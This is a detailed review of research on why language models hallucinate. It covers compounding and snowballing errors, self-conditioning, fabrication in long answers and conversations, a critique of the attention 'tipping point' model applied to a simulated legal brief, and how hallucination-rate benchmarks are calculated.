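For o1, the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. For example, it scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters. The gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with *i*, o1 was clearly better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also produced far more thinking text for the rare versions of two tasks, with about the same accuracy, so the extra text seems to have compensated for unfamiliarity.

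The effect of improbable answers was more persistent. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. o1 did far better than GPT-4, but the gap was still large, and o1 is now two years old.

### Known facts and wrong choices

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published in July 2026, Hu, Tong and colleagues tested frontier models to find out whether a model that gives a wrong answer lacks the necessary facts or has them and fails to use them.

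The researchers picked pairs of scientists with very similar careers and had a language model write a description that fitted both. They then added one fact that ruled out one of the pair. Given the description and both names, the tested model had to choose the scientist who matched. Separately, it answered two questions about the added fact, one for each scientist. The test has 2,925 items, and the researchers turned off web search and other tools.

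| Model and amount of thinking | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when both facts were known | Share of wrong choices made with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, none | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53% |
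| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80% |

In six of the eight settings, more than half of the errors occurred on items where the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Guessing would get half of these choices right, so a model could have failed to use what it knew on up to twice as many items as it got wrong. Thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT only slightly and Gemini not at all. Gemini's low error rates are somewhat suspect because Hu and colleagues used Gemini to help write the questions.

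When the researchers put both scientists' full profiles in the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings and had an error rate of 3.4% in the worst. So the models could easily compare two people when given the facts. They had trouble recalling the relevant fact and applying it at the same time when there was a plausible alternative.

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to shortcuts, associations so frequent in the training data that they outweigh the decisive detail in the prompt. Their theorem is roughly that the odds of the shortcut answer depend on how much more often its association occurs in pretraining. But they assume that, once the two candidates are fixed, the rest of the prompt does not change their relative weight, which is close to assuming the result. They also had no access to the training data, so they couldn't count how often any association occurs.

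One test by Hu and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which models just prefer famous names. Every model made fewer errors on the 61% of items where the wrong scientist was the more famous one than on the rest. For GPT-5.2 with high thinking, the error rate was 8.2% on those items and 13.5% on the others. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts instead link a person to a particular prize, post or field, which is plausible but untested.

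A second set of 500 questions requires no obscure knowledge. One example of the idea is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be there. On these questions, DeepSeek without reasoning chose the wrong answer 36.4% of the time, Claude 16.2%, GPT 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%. Some of the intended answers are debatable, such as messaging a busy projection operator instead of walking over. Still, the decisive information was in the prompt, so missing facts can't explain most of these errors.

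Both tests make the model choose between two options, so they don't measure how often it would abstain or invent a third. They do show that a question can be hard for a 2026 model because of how its parts interact, even when the model can handle each part alone.

### Errors over many steps

A task with many steps can fail even if each step is easy. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *pᵗ*. At 98% accuracy per step, that chance is about 67% for 20 steps and about 36% for 50.

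Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to find the number of steps *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

For a success rate of one half, *H* is about 34 steps at 98% per-step accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Small improvements in per-step accuracy therefore allow an already accurate model to complete much longer tasks.

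Both readings depend on the assumption that an error can never be repaired. Dziri and colleagues give a formula that relaxes it. Let ε be the chance that a model on the right track makes an error at the next step, and *c* the chance that a model on the wrong track gets back to the right answer. If *c* is constant, the probability *s*ₙ of being right after *n* steps is

*s*ₙ = (1 − ε − *c*) *s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*.

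With *c* = 0, this gives the same steady decline as before. With any other value, the probability of being right levels off at *c*/(*c* + ε). For example, if ε is 2% and the model repairs a tenth of its errors at each step, it will be right about 83% of the time, even on very long tasks. Dziri and colleagues assume that *c* is much smaller than ε because they consider only accidental recoveries. A model that checks its own work could have a much larger *c*, so their conclusion that long tasks almost always fail doesn't apply to it.

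Independence can also fail in the other direction, if errors make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

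Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of this group, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the error rate wasn't constant.

The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. When all the totals were correct, smaller models were somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, presumably because the text had become long, while the largest was close to perfect. As the share of wrong totals rose, models of every size became less accurate. Because the researchers controlled the errors, this is good evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones, an effect they call self-conditioning.

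### Snowballing

The same thing can happen within a single answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and the ChatGPT of the time 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The first token of the answer was "Yes" or "No" over 95% of the time.

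A model does only a limited amount of computation before each token. If a problem is large enough, that computation probably can't include all the steps needed to check whether a number is prime or trace a route. When the model answers before working through those steps, its answer is therefore often a guess, and it then has to write an explanation to match. For example, GPT-4 wrongly denied that 9677 is prime and supported this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677, when the product is 9685. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

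Across all three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false supporting claims as false when shown them on their own, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models could reject these claims but had written them anyway to justify an answer they had already given, so the fabrications did not come from missing knowledge in the ordinary sense.

The reported accuracy, 40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4, makes the models look worse at such questions than they were. Every number in the test was prime and the correct answer to every other question was "No", so a model that tended to answer "No" about primes and "Yes" to the rest would score far below chance. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. When GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning nearly always contained a snowballed error.

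*Mata* resembles these experiments. The lawyers asked ChatGPT for cases supporting a position it had already taken, and a reply that no such case existed would have undercut that position. This may have contributed to the fabrications, but the lawyers' demands would have pushed the model toward fabricating cases even if its first answer had been more careful.

One suggestion is that a model continues an error instead of correcting it because the error takes it into unfamiliar territory, since true facts and invented ones seldom appear together in the training data. Sinha and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Pretraining teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake. On this account, the text may well resemble the training data, and the model could be following the familiar pattern of an unreliable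 writer. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar account, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the link to the wrong output, just as a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely.

Researchers have also looked for the effect inside models. *Shadows in the Attention* (2025) reports that as experimenters add misleading context to a prompt, a model's attention and internal representations drift gradually until it gives a wrong answer. This is evidence that context can shift a model's internal state, but it is only indirect evidence about how a model misleads itself, because the added text did not come from the model's own earlier output. A shift in internal state also does not show that the model has moved to a region with less training data.

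### Accuracy along a long answer

Most of these experiments use sums or puzzles. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied models' long factual answers. He split each answer into separate claims, checked whether evidence supported them and estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed from the beginning to the end. The table gives results from LongFact++, one of his three benchmarks. The last column applies the estimated rise to the starting rate.

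| Model | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 153% | 28% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32% | 40% | 45% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 14% | 137% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51% | 26% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 80% | 46% |

The table doesn't support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. The bigger models made fewer unsupported claims at both the start and the end of their answers. Their relative rise is larger partly because they started from a lower rate. A model that begins with 63% unsupported claims can't more than double that figure. Still, the last claims in a long answer are noticeably less trustworthy than the first, so a good opening paragraph doesn't guarantee that the rest is reliable. The trend is less regular on some of his other tests.

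The decline may come from rarer facts rather than snowballing, since a biography usually opens with what the person is famous for and ends with minor posts and prizes. Chakrabarti checked whether errors cluster in neighbouring claims. In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio grew with model size. To reduce differences between easy and hard topics, he used only answers that contained both kinds of claim. But one part of an answer can still cover more obscure facts than another, and errors would then cluster even if none of them caused the next.

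He also tried an intervention, which uses a stronger model as a reference. At each point in the text and for each possible next token *x*, he defines the disagreement between the two as

δ(*x*) = log *p*(*x*, tested model) − log *p*(*x*, stronger model).

The average of δ measures how far apart the models are overall, and its variance, which he calls risk, measures how unevenly the disagreement is spread across the possible tokens. Wherever the disagreement was large, he adjusted the tested model's probabilities to reduce the variance without changing the average. In the best version for each of six models, this cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74%. When he made the adjustment only between one unsupported claim and the next claim, it prevented 21 to 60% of the second errors.

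That suggests that what happens after one error affects the next. However, the procedure takes probability away from tokens to which the stronger model assigns a much lower probability, so some of the benefit could come from that model's knowledge and not from breaking a chain of errors. The study also has a single author and covers models of at most 32 billion parameters, so someone should repeat it on larger ones.

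After the first unsupported claim, the tested model's own uncertainty fell by half within a single token, while its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. So even if an error leads a model away from well-covered text, the text that follows can quickly become ordinary by the model's own probabilities. For example, a model that has invented a prize can easily continue with a fluent sentence about the ceremony. The disagreement with the stronger model lasted longer, but three to five tokens is only a few words, so it can hardly explain errors several sentences later by itself.

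A decline in the average also doesn't show how individual answers go wrong. Each might get worse gradually, or each might change suddenly at a different point, as the physics account behind Restrepo and colleagues' paper proposes.

### Conversations

People often put a complex question to a chatbot in stages, adding details as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and their co-workers (2025) simulated this with 15 models and six kinds of task. The models performed 39% worse on average when a conversation revealed the requirements gradually than when a single prompt contained them all (one of the paper's figures gives 35%). Most of the loss occurred because the models produced good results much less consistently, although they were still capable of them. Once a model had gone wrong, it usually failed to recover.

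The experiment measures task success rather than hallucination. A program that omits a requirement given late fails the task but may contain nothing made up. The experiment is more relevant to how a fabrication starts than to how often one occurs, because a model that commits to an answer before it has all the information can then build on its early mistake.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues dispute this diagnosis in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026). They argue that models keep their abilities in conversation but misread what the user wants, and report that a method aimed at correcting these misreadings recovers much of the lost performance. If they are right, some of the decline comes from incomplete requests, not from the model's own earlier text. That would not rule out self-conditioning, which Sinha and colleagues found in a task where every instruction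 was complete and clear.

### Where reasoning models have improved

Reasoning models largely avoid self-conditioning in the running-total task. When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier total in the history was wrong. Training that rewards correct results may weaken the habit of continuing whatever pattern is in the text. The models also discard their thinking from earlier turns and start afresh, which likely helps, and in the examples the researchers read, the models did not refer back to their old answers. Removing the history also helped models that weren't using thinking, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

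Thinking also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single turn. Without any intermediate text, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than about six numbers from the dictionary. The researchers measured how many additions each reasoning model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. In 2025 the figures were 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would imply an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. Long chains of reasoning no longer have to fail on a task like this.

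Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, where models act as agents in simulated homes and online shops, and they caution that success at running totals is necessary but not sufficient for longer work. A model can redo an addition because the dictionary is still in the prompt, but it can check a claim about an obscure court case only if it can recall the case or look it up. In the scientist test, thinking cut Claude's error rate from 19% to under 3% on items where it knew both facts, but it still chose wrongly 29% of the time on the remaining items.

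## The tipping-point model of fabrication

Snowballing and self-conditioning explain why one mistake leads to more, but not when the first one will occur. Neil Johnson and Frank Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have tried to calculate that moment from the arithmetic inside a language model. Restrepo and colleagues base their claim about a "calculable step" on this work.

The tipping-point model starts with the attention head, a component that determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. Large models contain hundreds or thousands of heads, arranged in layers. In *Capturing AI's Attention*, Huo and Johnson (2025) pointed out that a head's arithmetic has the same form as the physics of interacting spins, which behave like tiny magnets. They illustrated this with a vocabulary of four words, THEY, ARE, GOOD and EVIL, each with three coordinates. After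 the prompt "THEY ARE", the next word was GOOD or EVIL depending on the coordinates they had given EVIL.

### How the model works

In later papers, each letter stands for a type of content instead of a word. A is neutral content, B is good content (such as correct statements), D is bad content (such as false ones) and C is anything else. Each type is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow.

The dot product of two vectors measures how well they match. It is calculated by multiplying their corresponding coordinates and adding the results. If A = (0.4, −0.3) and B = (0.8, 0), then A·B = 0.4 × 0.8 + (−0.3) × 0 = 0.32. The dot product is larger when the vectors point in similar directions, and also when they are longer.

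The model produces each new item of text in four steps.

1. It calculates the dot product of the latest item with every item so far, including itself.
2. It raises *e* to the power of each result and divides by the total. This gives attention weights that add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each item's vector by its weight and adds them up. The sum is the context vector, which Johnson and Huo compare to a compass needle.
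4. It calculates the dot product of the context vector with each type of content, outputs the type that scores highest, and returns to the first step.

Greedy decoding means always taking the highest score. Chatbots usually add some randomness, and Johnson and Huo expect this to blur a tipping point without removing it.

If the prompt contains only A, and A matches B better than it matches D, the first output is B. But if B·D is larger than B·B, so that good content matches bad content better than it matches itself, each B adds slightly more to D's score than to B's. Meanwhile, the prompt, which favours B, gets a shrinking share of the attention. Eventually D scores higher. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, describe this as attention spreading so thin that it "suddenly snaps".

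One can find the tipping point by asking when the two scores are equal. For a text with *m* items of type A followed by *n* of type B, the lead of B over D is proportional to

*m* exp(A·B/*T*) × A·(B − D) − *n* exp(B·B/*T*) × B·(D − B).

Setting this to zero gives the formula that Restrepo and colleagues print:

n* = [ *m* exp(A·B/*T*) × A·(B − D) ] / [ exp(B·B/*T*) × B·(D − B) ].

- n*, rounded up to a whole number, is how many correct outputs appear before the first false one.
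- *m* is the number of neutral items.
- A·(B − D) is how much each neutral item favours correct content over false content.
- B·(D − B) is how much each correct item favours false content over correct content.
- The exponentials reflect how much attention a correct item pays to A and to B.
- *T* is a fixed "temperature" that controls how sharply attention concentrates on the best matches.

If A·(B − D) is negative, the output is false from the start. If A·(B − D) is positive and B·(D − B) is negative, the output stays correct indefinitely. The formula therefore gives a delayed tip only when B·D exceeds B·B. This requires D's vector to be longer than B's, because the dot product of two vectors of equal length can't exceed the dot product of either one with itself.

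*Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) gives a more general formula, which replaces the numerator with a sum over all the items in the prompt, whatever their type. Under this formula, the prompt and the model's training fix the tipping point before the response begins.

### The simulated brief

To apply the model to *Mata*, Restrepo and colleagues wrote one prompt that states the facts, asks for an argument that bankruptcy paused the time limit, asks for supporting cases, and gives the filing date. They label the facts and the date A and the two requests C, so the prompt is ACCA. Their vectors are

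- A = (0.4, −0.3), the neutral facts
- B = (0.8, 0), correct legal analysis
- C = (−0.2, −0.2), the unsettled question
- D = (0.9, 0.5), legal falsehoods

with a third coordinate of zero throughout. Their printed results correspond to *T* = 1.

The last item in the prompt is an A. Its dot product is 0.25 with each A and −0.02 with each C, so each A gets about 28% of the attention and each C about 22%. The resulting context vector, (0.140, −0.257), matches A slightly better than B, so the first output is another A. The table shows the main steps.

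| Text so far | Highest score | Runner-up | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCA | A, 0.1331 | B, 0.1122 | A |
| ACCAA | A, 0.1589 | B, 0.1581 | A |
| ACCAAA | B, 0.1874 | A, 0.1754 | B |
| ACCAAABBBBBB | D, 0.4772 | B, 0.4719 | D |

So the model repeats the facts twice, gives six items of sound analysis and then produces a falsehood. Restrepo and colleagues supply text for each stage, ending with *Varghese*, but the calculation produces only letters, and no language model wrote this brief.

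They call C the "primary destabilizing element" and warn that the run of correct output makes a lawyer less careful just before the fabrication appears. That warning is sensible for any tool whose mistakes come late, but anyone can check the claim about C by doing the arithmetic.

### Recalculating the example

The formula has no term for C because Restrepo and colleagues assume that C is perpendicular to the plane containing A, B and D. C's dot product with both B and D would then be zero, so C couldn't shift the output towards either. But in the example all four vectors lie in the same plane, so the formula doesn't fit it. With the four A's that precede the first B, the formula gives 3.99, which rounds up to four correct outputs, while the simulation produces six.

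The missing two come from C, the unsettled question, which has the opposite effect to the one the paper describes. C·B is −0.16 and C·D is −0.28, so C·(B − D) is +0.12, which means C favours correct content (B) over false content (D). The next table, which is recalculated from the paper's vectors and does not appear in the paper, divides B's lead over D at the tipping step into the parts due to each kind of content.

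| Content in the text | Contribution to B's lead over D |
|---|---|
| Four A's (neutral facts) | +0.0326 |
| Two C's (unsettled question) | +0.0110 |
| Six B's (correct analysis) | −0.0490 |
| Total | −0.0054 |

The correct analysis causes the falsehood in this example, and the unsettled question delays it. A second recalculation changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Correct outputs before the first D |
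|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Drop both C's but keep the four A's | 4 |
| Drop both C's from the prompt and run the model again | 2 |
| Reverse C, making it (0.2, 0.2) | 1 |
| Shorten D's vector by 5% | 11 |
| Shorten D's vector by 12% | No D ever appears |

A lawyer in this simulated world who left out the unsettled question would get a falsehood sooner. Johnson and Huo had in effect already published this result in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), dated a month before the legal paper. They use the same A, B and D and the same prompt, ACCA, and give C = (−0.2, −0.2) as an example of content that delays the tip and C = (0.2, 0.2) as one that brings it forward. In their August 2025 paper, a vector nearly identical to the delaying one, (−0.15, −0.2), illustrates politeness.

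Under the general formula, an unsettled question can make a false output come sooner if the question's vector points towards D. Showing that this happens would require measuring the vector in a real model instead of choosing it by hand. Training determines a real model's vectors, so sparse data could in principle affect n*, but the papers give no rule for how. The example therefore provides no evidence that novel questions trigger fabrication.

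### From one head to many layers

A single attention head is a drastic simplification of a model with dozens of layers. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, July 2026) extends the theory to any number of layers. As in a real model, each layer in the extended theory adds its result to the vector it received, so part of the original text survives through every layer. The extension omits the normalization that rescales vectors and the networks that transform each token separately, and it uses one head per layer with no learned adjustments.

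With a single A as the prompt, the internal state at any later position is then a mixture of A and B. Let *s* be A's share of that mixture. The output tips to D when the state matches B and D equally well, which happens at

*s* = B·(D − B) / [(A − B)·(B − D)].

For the vectors in the simulated brief, the threshold is 0.08/0.19, or about 42%. The prompt's share falls as correct outputs accumulate, and once it drops below 42%, the next output is false. Each extra layer delays the tipping point by mixing some of the prompt back in. In the simplest version of the model, the delay soon levels off because attention in the deeper layers settles on very few tokens. About five effective layers are then enough to describe the behaviour of a system with up to 20.

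How widely attention spreads also matters in a real model. Huo and Johnson gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 360 prompts and switched off the exchange of information between tokens in one layer at a time. This changed the pattern of repetition in the output least in layers where attention was already concentrated. In some other layers, it reduced the output to a single repeated token. When they stripped GPT-2 down to its attention heads, it still began repeating itself, which is evidence that attention alone can produce a sudden change in output. In the theory, "tipping" covers both repetition and fabrications such as an invented court case, but these are different failures.

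In a separate simulation in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) restored the missing components by placing the A, B and D vectors in one complete layer, which they ran with 50 sets of random weights. The simple version tipped at step 4, while the complete layer tipped at step 5 in 40 of the 50 runs and at step 5.1 on average. The attention weights were a fixed pattern plus a little noise, so the simulation shows that the tip survives small disturbances but does not show whether it would survive training.

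### Tests on open models

To test the theory on real models, the physicists asked three loaded questions: "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?" They added "What is the capital of France?" as a control. For each question they chose six phrases to represent good answers, such as "The Earth is round", and six to represent bad ones. They ran the phrases through each model and averaged its internal activity in the next-to-last layer to obtain B and D. They then let the model add one token to the question, averaged the activity in the same way, and checked whether the result matched B or D better.

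In the February paper, Johnson and Huo did this with six models of 124 to 410 million parameters, giving 18 cases without the control. The formula correctly predicted whether the output would tip immediately or later in 16 of them, while always predicting "immediately" would have been right in 13. The formula's advantage over this simple guess could be luck. On a rough calculation that treats the cases as independent, a forecaster with a 13-in-18 chance of being right each time would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time.

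The May and July papers add Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and report 19 correct out of 21. Johnson and Huo compare this with a coin toss, a weak standard when most cases tip immediately. They acknowledge this imbalance, the possible dependence between cases, and the effect of the choice of phrases. The February results show why the phrases matter. When the physicists resampled their six phrases per category, the estimates for many individual combinations of model and question were compatible with a match to either side.

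A more basic problem is that the February paper uses the same test to predict an immediate tip and to observe one. It defines the tip as the first token where the model's internal state matches D at least as well as B. It predicts an immediate tip by making that comparison on the same state after the first token. As the methods are described, the observation therefore has to agree with any prediction of an immediate tip. The score of 19 out of 21 also relies on tips observed in the internal state, so much of the agreement comes from the definition.

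A check on the actual text is more informative. Johnson and Huo generated 300 tokens for each combination of the six smaller models and four questions, and had Anthropic's Claude label all 704 sentences as good or bad. Manual labels agreed perfectly with Claude's. On the loaded questions, the labels and the internal measure agreed on whether bad content appeared in 16 of 18 cases. In the other two, the internal measure flagged correct sentences containing negations, such as "The Earth is not flat". The sentences labeled bad included off-topic and degenerate ones as well as false ones, so even this check doesn't isolate hallucination.

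The method's trouble with negation suggests it would also struggle with legal citations. Since fabricated cases follow the same template as real ones, averages over six phrases of each kind might be almost identical. For a legal assistant, Johnson and Huo propose building B from case law and professional rules, and D from records of lawyers' misconduct. That might detect text resembling a disciplinary ruling, but it might miss *Varghese*, which looks like case law.

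None of these tests shows that the theory can predict the step at which a falsehood appears. They mostly sort cases into immediate and delayed tips, and few of the cases were delayed. The July score depends on the signs of dot products and does not require solving the new equation for many layers, so it hardly tests that equation.

### Forecasts for larger chatbots and conversations

The May paper proposes recalculating n* at every turn of a conversation to give a warning before the output goes wrong. The calculation takes little compute once someone has chosen the phrases for B and D, but it needs access to the model's internal activity, which the developer of a commercial chatbot has and its users don't.

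Johnson and Huo present six supporting tests, including the 21 cases and the simulation with random weights. In another test, they tracked the match with D minus the match with B through the 36 layers of Pythia-12B. For the question about a flat Earth, the difference slightly favoured the good answer in the first few layers, then favoured the bad one and grew to 405 times its early size. The difference grew at least 327-fold for every contested question they tried, compared with 25-fold for the capital of France. So the model builds the distinction between the two answers as it processes the text. One factual control is not enough to show that this growth is typical of questions a model gets wrong.

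They also varied the randomness of decoding in Pythia-12B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The output moved between repetitive, mixed and noisy patterns, which they regard as consistent with their equations. For commercial chatbots, they rely on reports by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that found harmful content in 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o replies to risky prompts. They match patterns in those results, such as harm rates that vary by topic, to features of the formula. This comparison is only qualitative because they couldn't inspect ChatGPT's internal activity. Harmful replies can be accurate, as when a chatbot gives practical advice on weapons, so they provide little evidence about fabrication.

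The largest test uses chat logs that Stanford researchers collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs contain 207,443 chatbot replies with enough earlier context to analyse. Johnson and Huo looked at which features of a conversation predicted an undesirable reply. The odds ratio was 4.7 for the share of earlier content that was undesirable and 2.7 for an undesirable message from the user just before the reply. The length of the conversation had almost no effect (1.04).

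Johnson and Huo argue that only their theory predicts this order, and that they published the prediction eleven months before the logs appeared. But the main text of their April 2025 paper gives a formula for a single response, not a forecast about turns in a conversation. Self-conditioning also predicts that the share of earlier errors will affect later output, as Sinha and colleagues found when they planted wrong totals in a model's history. And someone who discusses the same delusion throughout a conversation is likely to produce undesirable content both early and late. The analysis uses labels on messages, not vectors, so it can't distinguish Johnson and Huo's mechanism from these alternatives.

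### An outside test and the case for simplicity

Independent tests would be especially useful because Johnson co-founded d-AI-ta Consulting, which advises on the use of AI. He discloses this and says it isn't directly related to the February paper. One of the legal paper's authors is affiliated with the company.

In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) tested the underlying picture of attention as interacting spins, though not the formula for n*. They calculated how strongly each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads should favour the right answer over a wrong one on 20 simple prompts, such as "The opposite of hot is", and compared these figures with the preferences of the whole model. They describe the results as the first strong evidence for the theory in a real model.

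The best head had a correlation of about −0.70 with the model's preference, so the more strongly the model favoured the right answer, the more this head pushed against it. Bhattacharjee and Lee picked this head from 144 candidates. If the heads were independent and none had any real relationship with the answer, at least one would still show a correlation this strong about one time in ten.

Bhattacharjee and Lee then removed heads while the model completed "Lions are carnivores. Cows are", where it wrongly preferred "omnivores" to "herbivores". Removing the selected head barely changed the right answer's score relative to the wrong one, from −0.85 to −0.88. The score fell to −1.72 when they removed another head that had shown little correlation overall. They conclude that the output depends on many heads working with and against each other. This makes it harder to justify replacing all of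 them with a single effective head, as the formula for n* requires.

Johnson and Huo defend the simplification by comparing it with other areas of physics, where a physicist can explain why a solid is transparent from the behaviour of its atoms without describing every atom. Restrepo and colleagues similarly argue that a model of the dominant interaction can predict qualitative behaviour that remains in the full system. The May paper adds that restoring all the details would amount to rebuilding the AI. These arguments reasonably support the general idea that a model can change course abruptly without any randomness, but they give little support to the claim that the step at which it does so can be calculated. In the simulated brief, changing the length of one vector by 5% moves the falsehood from the seventh item of legal analysis to the twelfth.

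Huo and Johnson refer to the "massive over-simplifications" of the single-head version and say their theory does not cover every kind of failure. Yet in their abstract they describe a broad class of AI failures as a "foreseeable engineering risk".

Researchers could use the same methods to test the link with sparse data. Pythia's developers have published its training text, so researchers could count the documents on each of several hundred topics, measure B and D for each, and check whether B·D exceeds B·B more often for topics with few documents. They would also need to record false statements in the output, separately from the vectors.

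## Measured error rates on difficult and novel questions

Researchers can count how often models state falsehoods and check whether the rate rises with difficulty and novelty, even if nobody can calculate the step at which a falsehood will appear. The rates vary widely between tests: on long factual answers, models in the GPT-5 family have hallucination rates of about 1% on one test and over 60% on another. Much of this gap comes from how researchers chose the questions and what they counted as a hallucination.

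### What a hallucination rate counts

AA-Omniscience, the test from Artificial Analysis that deducts a point for a wrong answer, reports several measures. For the original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), software generated 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 subjects. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as wrong. Models get no search or other tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident.

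If *c* answers are correct, *p* partly correct and *i* incorrect, and the model abstains on *a* questions, then

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The hallucination rate here is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right. The table gives three of the 2025 results. The accuracy and hallucination rates come from the paper, and the other columns are calculated from them.

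| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Partly right or abstained | Wrong, of answers that were right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 62% | 58% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate because it usually abstained, but when it did answer, it was wrong more often than right. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the last column, while a developer who wants a model that searches when it needs to may care more about the hallucination rate.

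This way of calculating the rate can also make an improved model look worse. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 20%, or 10 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly. If a later version correctly answers 25 of the questions the first abstained on and still gets 10 wrong, the rate doubles to 40%, or 10 out of 25. A model can also score very well while answering few questions correctly. In early September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. That model is far too small to hold many of the answers and must have abstained on nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

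Tests of this kind are also designed to be hard. Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. One part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) started with facts that many users had shown an interest in, then kept only the questions that were challenging for models. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 ordinary questions right. If a test designer keeps its 50 failures and 50 of its successes, the model will be wrong on half the test, although users see an error only 5% of the time. A high error rate on a test selected for difficulty is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate in ordinary use.

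*HalluWorld* (2026) defines its "hard subset" as the 12 combinations of level and text format on which at least five models hallucinated at least 20% of the time. The best models average between 15% and 20% on that subset, but Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking turned on, hallucinated 46% of the time on one combination and never on another. So even questions chosen because several models failed them are not equally hard for every model.

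### Difficulty for people

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in Nature in 2024, is the most general test of whether models make more errors on questions that people find harder, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks including sums, anagrams, geography and science questions, and estimated how hard people would find each item. The models made more errors on the harder items, but no level of difficulty was low enough to rule out errors, and even the strongest models failed on some easy items.

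The larger change between generations was that models abstained less. Earlier models often avoided a question, while larger and more heavily tuned ones usually gave a plausible answer, and many of those answers were wrong. People who checked the output often missed these errors. In the later models, wrong answers became more common as questions got harder, partly because tuning had removed most of the evasions.

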